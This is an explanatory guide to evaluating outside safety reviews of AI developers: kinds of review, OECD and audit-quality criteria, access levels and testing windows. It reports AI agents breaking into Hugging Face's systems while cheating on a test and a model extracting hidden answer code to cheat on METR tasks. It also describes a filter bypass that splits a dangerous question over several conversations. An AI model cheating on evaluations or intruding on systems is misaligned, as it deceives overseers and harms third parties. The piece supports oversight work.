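# How to judge outside safety audits and advisory work at AI developers

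## What are outside reviews of AI developers, and what does evaluating one involve?

In an outside review, people not employed by an AI developer assess the safety of its models or practices. AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train advanced AI models. Reviewers come from nonprofits, government institutes and, more recently, consulting firms. Some test a model. Others read the company's safety documents, interview its staff after an accident, or work in its offices for several weeks.

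Developers have commercial reasons to judge their own safety favorably, and the public cannot easily check their judgments because much of the evidence is confidential. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

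Evaluating a review means asking whether the reviewers did sound work and whether anybody is safer as a result. The answers can differ, because a developer may ignore an excellent report, and a sloppy one may still lead to a useful fix.

### Kinds of review

The most familiar kind is testing a model before release. Reviewers get early access to the model and look for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, as Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. That test covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo's list of assessments, *Scheming research*. The amount of work involved in "external testing" can vary widely. AI Lab Watch, a blog about developers' safety practices, distinguishes red-teaming, in which a few specialists each spend perhaps ten hours trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model,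 from model evaluation, in which a team runs standardised tests that it may have spent 10,000 hours building. The figures are rough, but a reader told only that "outsiders tested the model" should want to know which of these took place.

A reviewer can also work from documents. A risk report is a developer's own written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose, and the reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed that section. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support the claim, though the claim could still be true.

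Reviews of test methods are narrower. The reviewer asks whether the developer can learn what it wants to know from its experiments. Outside assessors did this for gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released for anyone to download and modify.

A compliance review checks whether a developer keeps its own promises. Most large developers make these promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, proposes who could do the checking, what they could look at and what they could disclose, but does not report a finished review. Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and give outsiders more confidence, but also to bring security risks, extra cost and possible damage to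 the developer's reputation.

Incident investigations begin after something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on computers with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR documented the episode with Redwood Research, another research nonprofit, and went on to investigate incidents at Anthropic, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR proposes to investigate such incidents by reading the agents' transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

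In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems and staff. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to in November 2026. Transluce's staff will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", where a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task. The pilot is therefore also a review of test methods. "Embedded" describes where reviewers work and what they can access, so an embedded team may do any of the other kinds of outside review.

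In advisory engagements, by contrast, outsiders help the developer make decisions or improve, and they owe the public no conclusion. OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, for example, guides the company's work on mental health. Some work is hard to classify as either advice or assessment. Goodfire, one of the organisations that OpenAI brought in alongside Transluce, will analyse models during training to help find faults. Its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but it will also publish what it discovers. Anyone evaluating that work must first decide whether to judge it as advice or as a public check.

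### A short history

Few reviewers saw models before release in 2023 and 2024. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but about a year later the blog AI Lab Watch could find no sign that it had received special access since. The only recent case the blog found was Google DeepMind, which had shared models with the UK government's AI safety institute but left the safety training in place and did not let the testers retrain them. Testing before release became common among leading developers in 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers, that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and had worked with the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. That October, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage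 Risk Report* (2025), on whether Anthropic's models might undermine human work or oversight. Reviewers then began working inside the companies. From February 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents in use within Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For that assessment, 80,000 Hours recounts in *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be a malicious Claude and looking for ways to escape notice. The Hugging Face break-in strengthened the case for such access. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. By mid-November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced embedded programmes.

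### What reviewers contribute

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, assigns three functions to third-party assessments: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking whether the developer's own assessment holds up. The reviewer may re-run important tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold. She may instead study the tests' design without running them, asking, for instance, whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a biological weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Or she may follow the whole chain of reasoning from the results to the decision to release, looking for errors such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety. Each method can miss problems. Re-running a badly designed test reproduces the same misleading number. Studying a test's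 design will not expose a mistake in the code that runs it. And documents describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they perform under attack.

To check robustness, reviewers use their own methods to test whether the developer's conclusion holds. This includes adversarial testing, in which they try to defeat a model's safeguards with techniques a criminal might use. Supplementation is the most modest of the Forum's functions. Outsiders design or run tests because the developer lacks some expertise or is short of staff during a busy period. They hardly examine the developer's claims, so it would be odd to criticize them for not challenging those claims. It would also be odd for the developer to present their help as independent confirmation.

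The Forum's account describes what its members do and does not cover auditing. The main source on auditing is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a paper led by AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The paper defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, system or organisation, such as how well a model can plan a cyberattack, and need not start from anyone's claim. "Assessment" covers either activity or both.

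An audit is a stricter kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate, that the organisation meets the relevant standards, or both. It therefore needs a standard or a claim to check against, and it ends in a conclusion others can rely on. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" more strictly still, as combining verification with evaluation and relying on deep, secure access to non-public information. They wrote that auditing of this kind did not yet exist in December 2025, though they counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

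According to the same paper, the public tends to believe that a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors take on a more limited job. A developer that calls two weeks of outside testing an "audit" encourages the same misunderstanding.

### Output, outcome and impact

Suppose a fire inspector visits a restaurant and writes a report that lists a locked emergency exit and a dead smoke alarm. The report is the *output* of the inspection. The owner unlocks the door and replaces the alarm. These changes are the *outcome*, which is what somebody does differently after the review. The *impact* is how much lower the risk of death or injury is than it would have been without the inspection.

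The last clause makes impact hard to establish because it requires comparing the restaurant as it is with the restaurant as it would have been had the inspector never come. Nobody can observe that second case, which is called the *counterfactual*. The owner may have already ordered a new alarm, in which case the inspector deserves no credit for it, or he may lock the door again the next evening. It is also possible to underestimate an inspection's impact. An owner who expects an inspector may repair everything the week before, so that she finds nothing and her visit seems pointless, although it prompted all the repairs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers may likewise respond to expected reviews by investing earlier in safeguards.

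An inspection can also do harm. If the staff believe the whole building is safe because it has a certificate, even though the inspector never looked at the kitchen, they may stop checking the fire extinguishers. *False assurance* is confidence that a review creates but its evidence does not justify.

The gpt-oss review shows how far along this chain the public evidence about AI developers tends to reach. OpenAI had tried to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do by retraining the models for biological or cyber attacks. Few organisations outside the big laboratories could have repeated those experiments, so the reviewers spent several weeks reading the methods and results, and their output was a set of recommended improvements. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company changed its final retraining process in response, recorded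 which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting others. This outcome is unusually well documented, though the account is the developer's own. The impact is much less clear. A better estimate of the danger lowers the danger only if it leads OpenAI to release or protect the models differently than it otherwise would have.

The same gap appears in stronger cases. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The link from output to outcome looks solid, and the fixes probably reduced risk. How much depends on how serious the problems were and whether the developers' own teams would have found them in time. Apollo Research, which has an interest in the success of embedded work, concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much"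 if its findings have little influence on decisions.

### Who needs to judge a review

Developers want to know whether the reviewers found anything their own staff had missed, and whether the review was worth the effort. That effort can be considerable. Anthropic said its early collaboration with METR needed "significant science and engineering support" from the company. Developers see more of what a review changed than anyone else does, but they also have the most to gain from a flattering account of it.

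METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers provide model access and computing credits, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Other funders, such as foundations, must therefore pay the salaries. A foundation that does so should care most about impact, including whether the same money would reduce more risk elsewhere.

Regulators mainly need to decide whether a private review can replace some of their own checking, and what should happen to a reviewer whose work proves negligent. Insurers need findings in a standard, quantified form so that they can compare developers and price policies. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have excluded harms from AI altogether because the risks are so poorly characterised. A perceptive essay on a developer's safety culture might be of almost no use to an underwriter, even if it helps the developer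 a great deal.

The public mostly has to decide how far to trust a conclusion without being able to see the evidence for it. The developer can often demand that confidential material be removed before publication. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it read an unredacted version. Other readers had the redacted version and METR's account of how the two differed.

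Finally, reviewers need to judge their own work. If they found no sign of deception in a model, they need to ask whether their tests would have caught it. They have professional reasons to want an honest answer, but they depend on developers' goodwill for access, and sometimes for money.

One review can therefore deserve different verdicts on different questions. When METR criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it told the public that a reassuring claim lacked support and told Anthropic where to strengthen its case. To learn whether the work reduced any risk, a funder would still need to find out what Anthropic did next.

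## By what criteria should a review be judged?

Aid agencies usually judge projects by criteria from the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries. In 1991 the committee set out five criteria: relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. It redefined them in the OECD's *Evaluation Criteria* (2019) and added a sixth, coherence. The criteria apply to any "intervention", which the OECD defines broadly enough to include policy advice and the work of private companies, so a review of an AI developer fits fairly well.

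Accountants have their own framework for judging audits. An evaluator of AI reviews needs both, because each leaves out something important.

### Six criteria from foreign aid

A review is *relevant* if it is "doing the right things", which means addressing a risk that matters, while a decision is open, in a form the decision-maker can use. The evidence for this is in the review's contract, the dates of the report and the decision, and the decision-maker's recollections.

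*Coherence* is whether the review added to what the developer's own staff, government testers and other reviewers were doing. An evaluator can check this by comparing the scope and methods of every review of the same model. Deliberately repeating a test that gave a surprising result is useful, so the OECD's view that duplication should be avoided needs adjusting here. It still applies when two teams waste money by unknowingly running the same attacks on a model.

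*Effectiveness* means achieving the objectives, with more weight on the important ones. A review's main objective is usually to answer a question, so the main test is whether the answer was correct. The evaluator would compare the report with the contract, then with later evidence. If a hobbyist bypasses a safeguard a month after the reviewers called it solid, that counts against them.

*Efficiency* covers cost and timeliness. The OECD judges efficiency by comparing an intervention with the feasible alternatives, and notes that the cheapest may not be the best if it achieves too little. For a review, the evidence includes fees, delivery dates and the hours the developer's engineers spent helping. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit at their lowest level of assurance could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more.

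The OECD defines *impact* as significant higher-level effects, good or bad, intended or not. For AI reviews, the most important effect is lower risk, so the evaluator needs a record of what the developer decided before and after the review, and some estimate of what it would have done without the review. False assurance is also an impact, a negative one.

*Sustainability* is about whether the net benefits last, which an evaluator could check by repeating a test after the next few model updates.

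The OECD warns against applying these criteria mechanically. When it consulted users in 2018, many complained that evaluations tried to cover too many criteria and questions. A foundation deciding whether to renew a grant can reasonably spend most of its effort on impact and hardly any on coherence.

### What the accountants add

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international standards for auditors, released its framework for audit quality in February 2014 (FM magazine, *New international framework takes broad look at audit quality*). The framework, which appears in the IAASB's *Supplement to the Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance* (2022), has five elements, the first of which concerns the auditors themselves.

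*Inputs* are the auditors' values, skills and available time. For a review of biological safeguards, an evaluator would want the team to include a biologist and someone who knows how to attack language models, and would want timesheets showing that they had enough time. *Process* is the rigour of the work and the checks on it. Good working notes are evidence of this because they let another team repeat the review. Brundage and colleagues suggest repeating AI audits by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether it reaches a similar conclusion.

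*Outputs* include the published opinion, private reports to the board and managers, and improvements to the accounts that outsiders never see. *Interactions* are the dealings between auditors, managers, boards, regulators and investors. An evaluator of an AI review could read the correspondence to see how fast the developer answered questions and whether the reviewers pressed for better answers when the first ones were poor. *Context* includes the law, the deadline and the surrounding culture, including whether junior staff feel able to contradict senior ones.

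Timesheets are worth looking at because the results of an audit are a poor guide to its quality. The IAASB observes that if nobody finds errors in a company's audited accounts, there may have been no errors to find. A missed error doesn't prove that the audit was bad either, since auditors aim for reasonable rather than absolute assurance and a good forger can fool competent people.

When reviewers report that they found no way past an AI system's safeguard, they may have tested a strong safeguard well or a weak one badly, and the two reports can look identical. If they report that they did find a way past, anyone with access can check by trying it. So the quality of the reviewers' work matters most when they report finding no way past.

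The OECD's six criteria do not include independence. The OECD wrote them with aid programmes in mind, and a well supplies water regardless of who paid for it. But a review produces a judgement, which is worth less if the reviewer was afraid of losing the client. The IAASB puts independence near the top of its list.

The accountants' framework has the opposite weakness because it covers little beyond the report. It lists better financial reporting as an output, but an evaluator could work through all five elements without finding out whether investors lost less money to fraud. The IAASB also cautions that its framework is not enough to judge an individual audit, because so much depends on the evidence the auditors gathered about that company's risks.

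### Relevance in full

A careful, honest review can still examine the wrong risk. Brundage and colleagues divide the risks that auditors should cover into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Few reviews will cover all four, so the evaluator should use the developer's own risk report and incident record to check whether the chosen risk was among the serious ones for that developer at that time. The list of exclusions is often more informative than the list of topics, especially if the reviewers explain each exclusion.

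Reviewers can choose the right risk to examine and still study the wrong object. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part as the whole, as when someone tests a model in isolation and draws conclusions about the company's safety. A review confined to the public product would also miss any harm done by a model that staff use only internally.

Compliance reviews can mislead in a similar way. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which check whether the safety framework and its implementation are enough for the risk. If a developer keeps every promise in a weak framework, a compliance review will correctly report that it did, but a regulator will learn very little about whether the promises were good enough.

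The OECD wants the people affected by an intervention, not only its funders, to have a say in which needs are most urgent. Developers can substantially influence the scope of the reviews they agree to, but the people who would die in an engineered pandemic are not party to the contract. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the scope would have looked sensible to someone outside the company.

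Timing is easier to check. The evaluator needs to know when the reviewers delivered their findings and when the developer made its decision, and needs some sign that the developer could still have decided differently. If the developer had already announced the launch and signed contracts with customers, a meeting the day before launch to "consider the findings" may have been a formality. Findings that arrive after launch can still be useful, because the developer can patch or withdraw the model, but changing course is harder by then.

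A review can also lose its relevance while it is under way. Under the OECD's definition, a relevant intervention must continue to meet needs "if circumstances change". Circumstances at AI developers change constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company alters the model or the software around it. They propose that every certificate state the conditions under which it is valid, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

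A review can also be judged by whether its findings are in a form its readers can use. An engineer needs the exact steps that defeated a safeguard, while a board member deciding on a release needs a plain conclusion and some idea of how sure the reviewers are. Suppose a report states that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A busy executive will probably read this as permission to go ahead. But Brundage and colleagues give a similar conclusion as an example of their lowest level of assurance, and an audit at that level cannot detect abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out. The executive therefore also needs to know how hard the testers tried. A simple check is to ask the decision-makers what they took the report to mean, then ask the reviewers whether that is what they meant.

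### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer plans to launch a chatbot in four weeks. It has built a filter to block requests for help making biological weapons, and it pays three outside specialists $300,000 to spend two weeks trying to get past the filter. They have the same access as a paying customer.

They succeed by spreading one dangerous question over several harmless-looking conversations. The developer changes the filter before launch, but the two weeks have ended and nobody outside the company tests the change. An evaluator later scores the review from 0 to 4 on each of the OECD's criteria.

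| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3 | The risk was grave and the report came nine days before the launch decision, with steps the engineers could follow. It left out the version sold to businesses. |
| Coherence | 1 | A government institute was trying many of the same attacks that month, and neither team knew about the other. |
| Effectiveness | 2 | The reviewers found a serious hole. They tested only in English and could not say whether the repair worked. |
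| Efficiency | 3 | They delivered on time and found something that the developer's staff had missed in two months. A public bounty might have cost less, but could have spread the method before the repair. |
| Impact | 2 | The repair probably made misuse harder. Nobody knows how many people would have found the hole, or could have used what they got through it. |
| Sustainability | 1 | The developer retrains the filter every few months and did not add the attack to its routine tests. |

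The audit-quality framework covers other features of the same case. Inputs were mixed, because the reviewers had plenty of skill but too little time. The process was middling, since the reviewers kept full logs but no colleague checked their work. The outputs were a good private report and a poor public summary, which didn't mention that anyone had beaten the filter. Interactions were good, because the engineers answered questions the same day. The context was bad, because the company had already advertised the launch date and everybody knew what a delay would cost.

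The six scores in the table add up to 12 out of 24. A hypothetical second review, of an old filter that the developer had already decided to scrap, could get the same total. The specialists find every weakness they were looking for, at half the price, and no other team is doing similar work, so the review gets 4 each for effectiveness, efficiency and coherence. It gets 0 each for relevance, impact and sustainability, because the findings bear on no decision and produce no benefit that could last.

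The first review fixed a real hole, while the second achieved nothing unless the new filter happens to share a weakness with the old one. The total doesn't show this difference because a high score on one criterion can offset a zero on another, but no amount of efficiency makes up for studying a filter that nobody will use. Changing the weights only partly helps. If relevance counts double, the first review wins by 15 to 12, but the second still gets 43% of the available marks.

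It is better to treat relevance as pass-or-fail, so that a review that fails gets no total, however well it scores on the other criteria. When a review concludes that a safeguard works, the soundness of its testing should also be pass-or-fail, since a reassuring conclusion from weak tests can do more harm than no conclusion. Even for reviews that pass, the reasons in the right-hand column are more useful than the total. The 2 for impact is mostly a guess, and adding it to the firmer scores makes the total look more exact than it is.

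### When the criteria conflict

Few reviews could score 4 on everything, because some criteria conflict, most obviously speed and depth. The IAASB notes that some users of accounts want auditors to gather as much evidence and challenge managers as much as possible, while managers may want the audit to be quick, cheap and undisruptive. An AI review also has a good reason to be quick, since a report is relevant only if it arrives before the decision it is meant to inform. But Brundage and colleagues expect a review of a few weeks to catch only fairly glaring problems. Detecting cherry-picked test results, or a gap between policy and practice, takes months.

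Financial auditors have met tighter deadlines partly by doing more work before the accounting year ends. AI reviewers could likewise study a developer's security and decision-making well in advance, since these change slowly, and leave the last weeks for the model. This would reduce the conflict between speed and thoroughness but not remove it, because the finished model may exist only shortly before launch. A shallow report that admits its limits is usually more useful for the launch decision than a thorough one that arrives a month late, though the thorough one may be more useful for the next model.

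Candour to the developer can also conflict with disclosure to the public. Employees may say less to a reviewer if they expect their words to be published. Accountants have had a similar debate over whether regulators should publish their inspection findings on named audit firms. The IAASB calls the debate "finely balanced": publicity gives firms a reason to improve, but it may also make them defensive. With biological risks, publishing a full account of a weakness in a safeguard also shows attackers how to exploit it.

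Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, relevant executives and in some cases regulators, and let the company publish a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. This seems about right, provided the auditor applies a meaningful standard of fairness. In the invented example, the public summary could have disclosed that the reviewers got past the filter and that nobody outside the company had tested the repair, without describing the method, which the company was justified in keeping secret. Keeping the filter's failure secret mainly protected the company's reputation.

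Making reviews comparable across developers conflicts with tailoring each review to one company. Insurers and regulators would like every company to take the same tests. But developers who know the tests can work on passing them instead of on being safe, and the tests may become outdated as models change. If every reviewer devises its own tests, developers can look for a lenient reviewer. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods vary, which makes reviews somewhat less comparable but better suited to each company.

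How to resolve conflicts between criteria depends on the review's purpose. The OECD gives evaluation two purposes, accountability and learning, which also apply to reviews. If a developer wanted help finding its mistakes, a frank private report may be the right choice, but a review meant to reassure the public has to give the public some information. An evaluator should decide which purpose applies, and which criteria matter most for it, before reading the findings, because they could otherwise favor the criteria on which the review did well.

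## Did the reviewer see enough to support its conclusions?

Reviewers who report finding no problem may have spent a weekend with a public chatbot or a year with the developer's internal records. To judge their conclusion, a reader needs to know what they could see, how long they had, and whether they had the skill and methods to find a problem if there was one. The reader can then check whether the conclusion goes beyond the evidence.

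### How far inside the reviewers got

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access to a model. With *black-box* access, testers send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes also the working it writes out before answering (its chain of thought). *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets testers retrain the model on their own data. With *white-box* access, testers can see and change all of the model's internal calculations.

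Depth of access matters because testers can try only a tiny share of the questions users might ask. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to some dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but if a million people each asked once, about 100 of them would get it. A tester who can see the model's output probabilities could estimate the danger without waiting for the answer to turn up. A tester who can retrain the model can also bring out abilities that its safety training hides.

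Black-box access varies a good deal. A model may fail to explain how to make a toxin because it lacks the information or because the developer trained it to refuse. Testers can tell the difference if the developer gives them access to a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by the depth of access and the amount of information the developer shares. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, perhaps just yes-or-no statements about the developer's own tests. They think it might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model much more capable than its predecessor. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose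 AI asks developers to give outside testers "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means in practice. The three levels are an attempt to specify it.

Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits, including what the auditors learn about the company. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from limited to very high confidence.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
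|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and written assurances | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety policies | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions; interviews across departments | Months at least | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems in whatever the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
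| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

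The biggest practical difference is between the two lowest levels. At AAL-1 the auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them, and their conclusion covers little about the company beyond the system they tested. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. For example, they re-run some of the developer's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers are using. A conclusion at AAL-3 is highly likely to be true, but Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expected the company to exploit every chance to deceive still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high. They suggest that governments might need AAL-4, which is meant for such a reader, to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

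Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, roughly those that in the past year released a model within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they judged the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, not yet feasible. With enough investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, at a cost of several million dollars a year.

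In both schemes, access ranges from black-box to white-box, documents matter as well as the model, and the most intrusive reviews are reserved for the most serious risks. This agreement on the main points is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aidan Homewood and Stephen Casper worked on both papers. The schemes also define some levels differently. Brundage and colleagues include the model's raw scores for each possible next word in AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box access. A reviewer who claims a level should therefore say which scheme it comes from and list what the developer provided.

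Neither scale works well for a review that was deep in one respect and shallow in another, as some of the most interesting reviews have been. For those, describing the reviewer's access to the model, access to information, and time separately is more useful than assigning a single grade.

### How long they had

Reviewers have usually had much less than 20 business days. The European code says at least that long is appropriate for most evaluations. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says testers often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially new system.

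*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, is the most convenient record of testing times. It quotes the figures in developers' system cards (the safety documents they publish with a model) and in METR's reports. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so anyone relying on a particular figure should check it against the source. The last row of the table below comes from NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, which drew on a disclosure by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology.

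| Model and release | Reviewer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
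| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 working days |

Other sources support some of these figures. Charnock and colleagues also give a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its longest window for an outside tester of GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

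The GPT-5 review came closest to the European standard. METR received a first version of the model four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks on the evaluation. For Astra, SecureBio agreed to five business days and cut the scope of its assessment to fit, but got only four days. The table mixes different reviewers and covers only models whose review time was disclosed, so it can't establish a trend. Still, it shows no sign that review windows were getting longer. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that he expects the shortage of time to get worse.

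In a week or two, testers can run tests they already have. According to Charnock and colleagues, they usually lack the time to design new tests, build the software a model needs to perform at its best, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. These omissions all tend to make a model look less capable than it is. Apollo Research faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It expected the experiments it wanted to take a long time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. That was the right decision, and more useful to the public than a reassuring paragraph based on old tests.

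Longer windows also have a drawback, because the developer may change the model during the 20 days and the testers may end up studying something other than what it releases. Some reviews don't depend on a launch date. For example, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results in October 2026.

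The Future of Life Institute's index compares outside testing at eight developers as of late 2025, partly from the companies' own survey answers. It reports nothing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. OpenAI named nine outside testers and said they finished after it had deployed the model widely among its own staff. Anthropic named the UK institute and Apollo. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, named an academy under a government ministry. xAI claimed to give testers the most time, more than five weeks, and Google DeepMind came next with three to five weeks. Neither company named its testers, so outsiders cannot ask them whether they agree. Google DeepMind's own staff also rated the severity of the testers' findings and wrote the reports.

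The deepest access any of the eight reported was to a helpful-only model or one with its safety filters off. Both count as black-box access under Charnock and colleagues' classification. As far as the index shows, no developer had let outside testers look inside a model before release.

### Skill, method and the reach of the conclusion

Reviewers also need the skill to use their time and access well. Black-box results depend heavily on how well the tester can get a model to perform at its best, so a failure to find an ability may reflect the tester's limits. The report should include who did the work, how many people there were, and what similar systems they had tested before. The supply of suitable people is limited. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR he estimates there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world.

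Even skilled testers can draw conclusions only about what their method tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings of the test. If a reviewer tested a model in 200 invented office scenarios, the conclusion should mention those scenarios. The evidence wouldn't support a general claim that the model "does not deceive".

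Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which reviewers mistake a part for the whole. For example, a developer runs many models at once, and the reviewers may have tested the best-behaved one. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single conversation may still do harm as part of software that splits a job into innocent-looking steps. A company may also protect its public service well but leave its stored models poorly secured, so a thief could run a stolen model without the safeguards the reviewers praised.

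Reviewers often have to trust that they tested the right model. SecureBio saw several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". This careful wording makes clear that the link between the tested model and the released one rests on OpenAI's word.

### One test, three answers

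METR's June 2026 evaluation of the same model shows how much a result can depend on a scoring choice. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software.

METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR had to decide what to do with the attempts that involved cheating.

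METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. This probably understates the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

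METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. If it had reported only 11.3 hours, it could truthfully have said that it followed its standard method, and most readers would not have known that another defensible choice gave an estimate more than twenty times as long.

METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in what models can do. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test contributed rather little to it. Someone who read only that "METR tested the model and found it below the threshold" would assume that the test had been decisive.

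### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident had a different problem. There was plenty of evidence, but the investigators at first had only a small, unrepresentative part of it.

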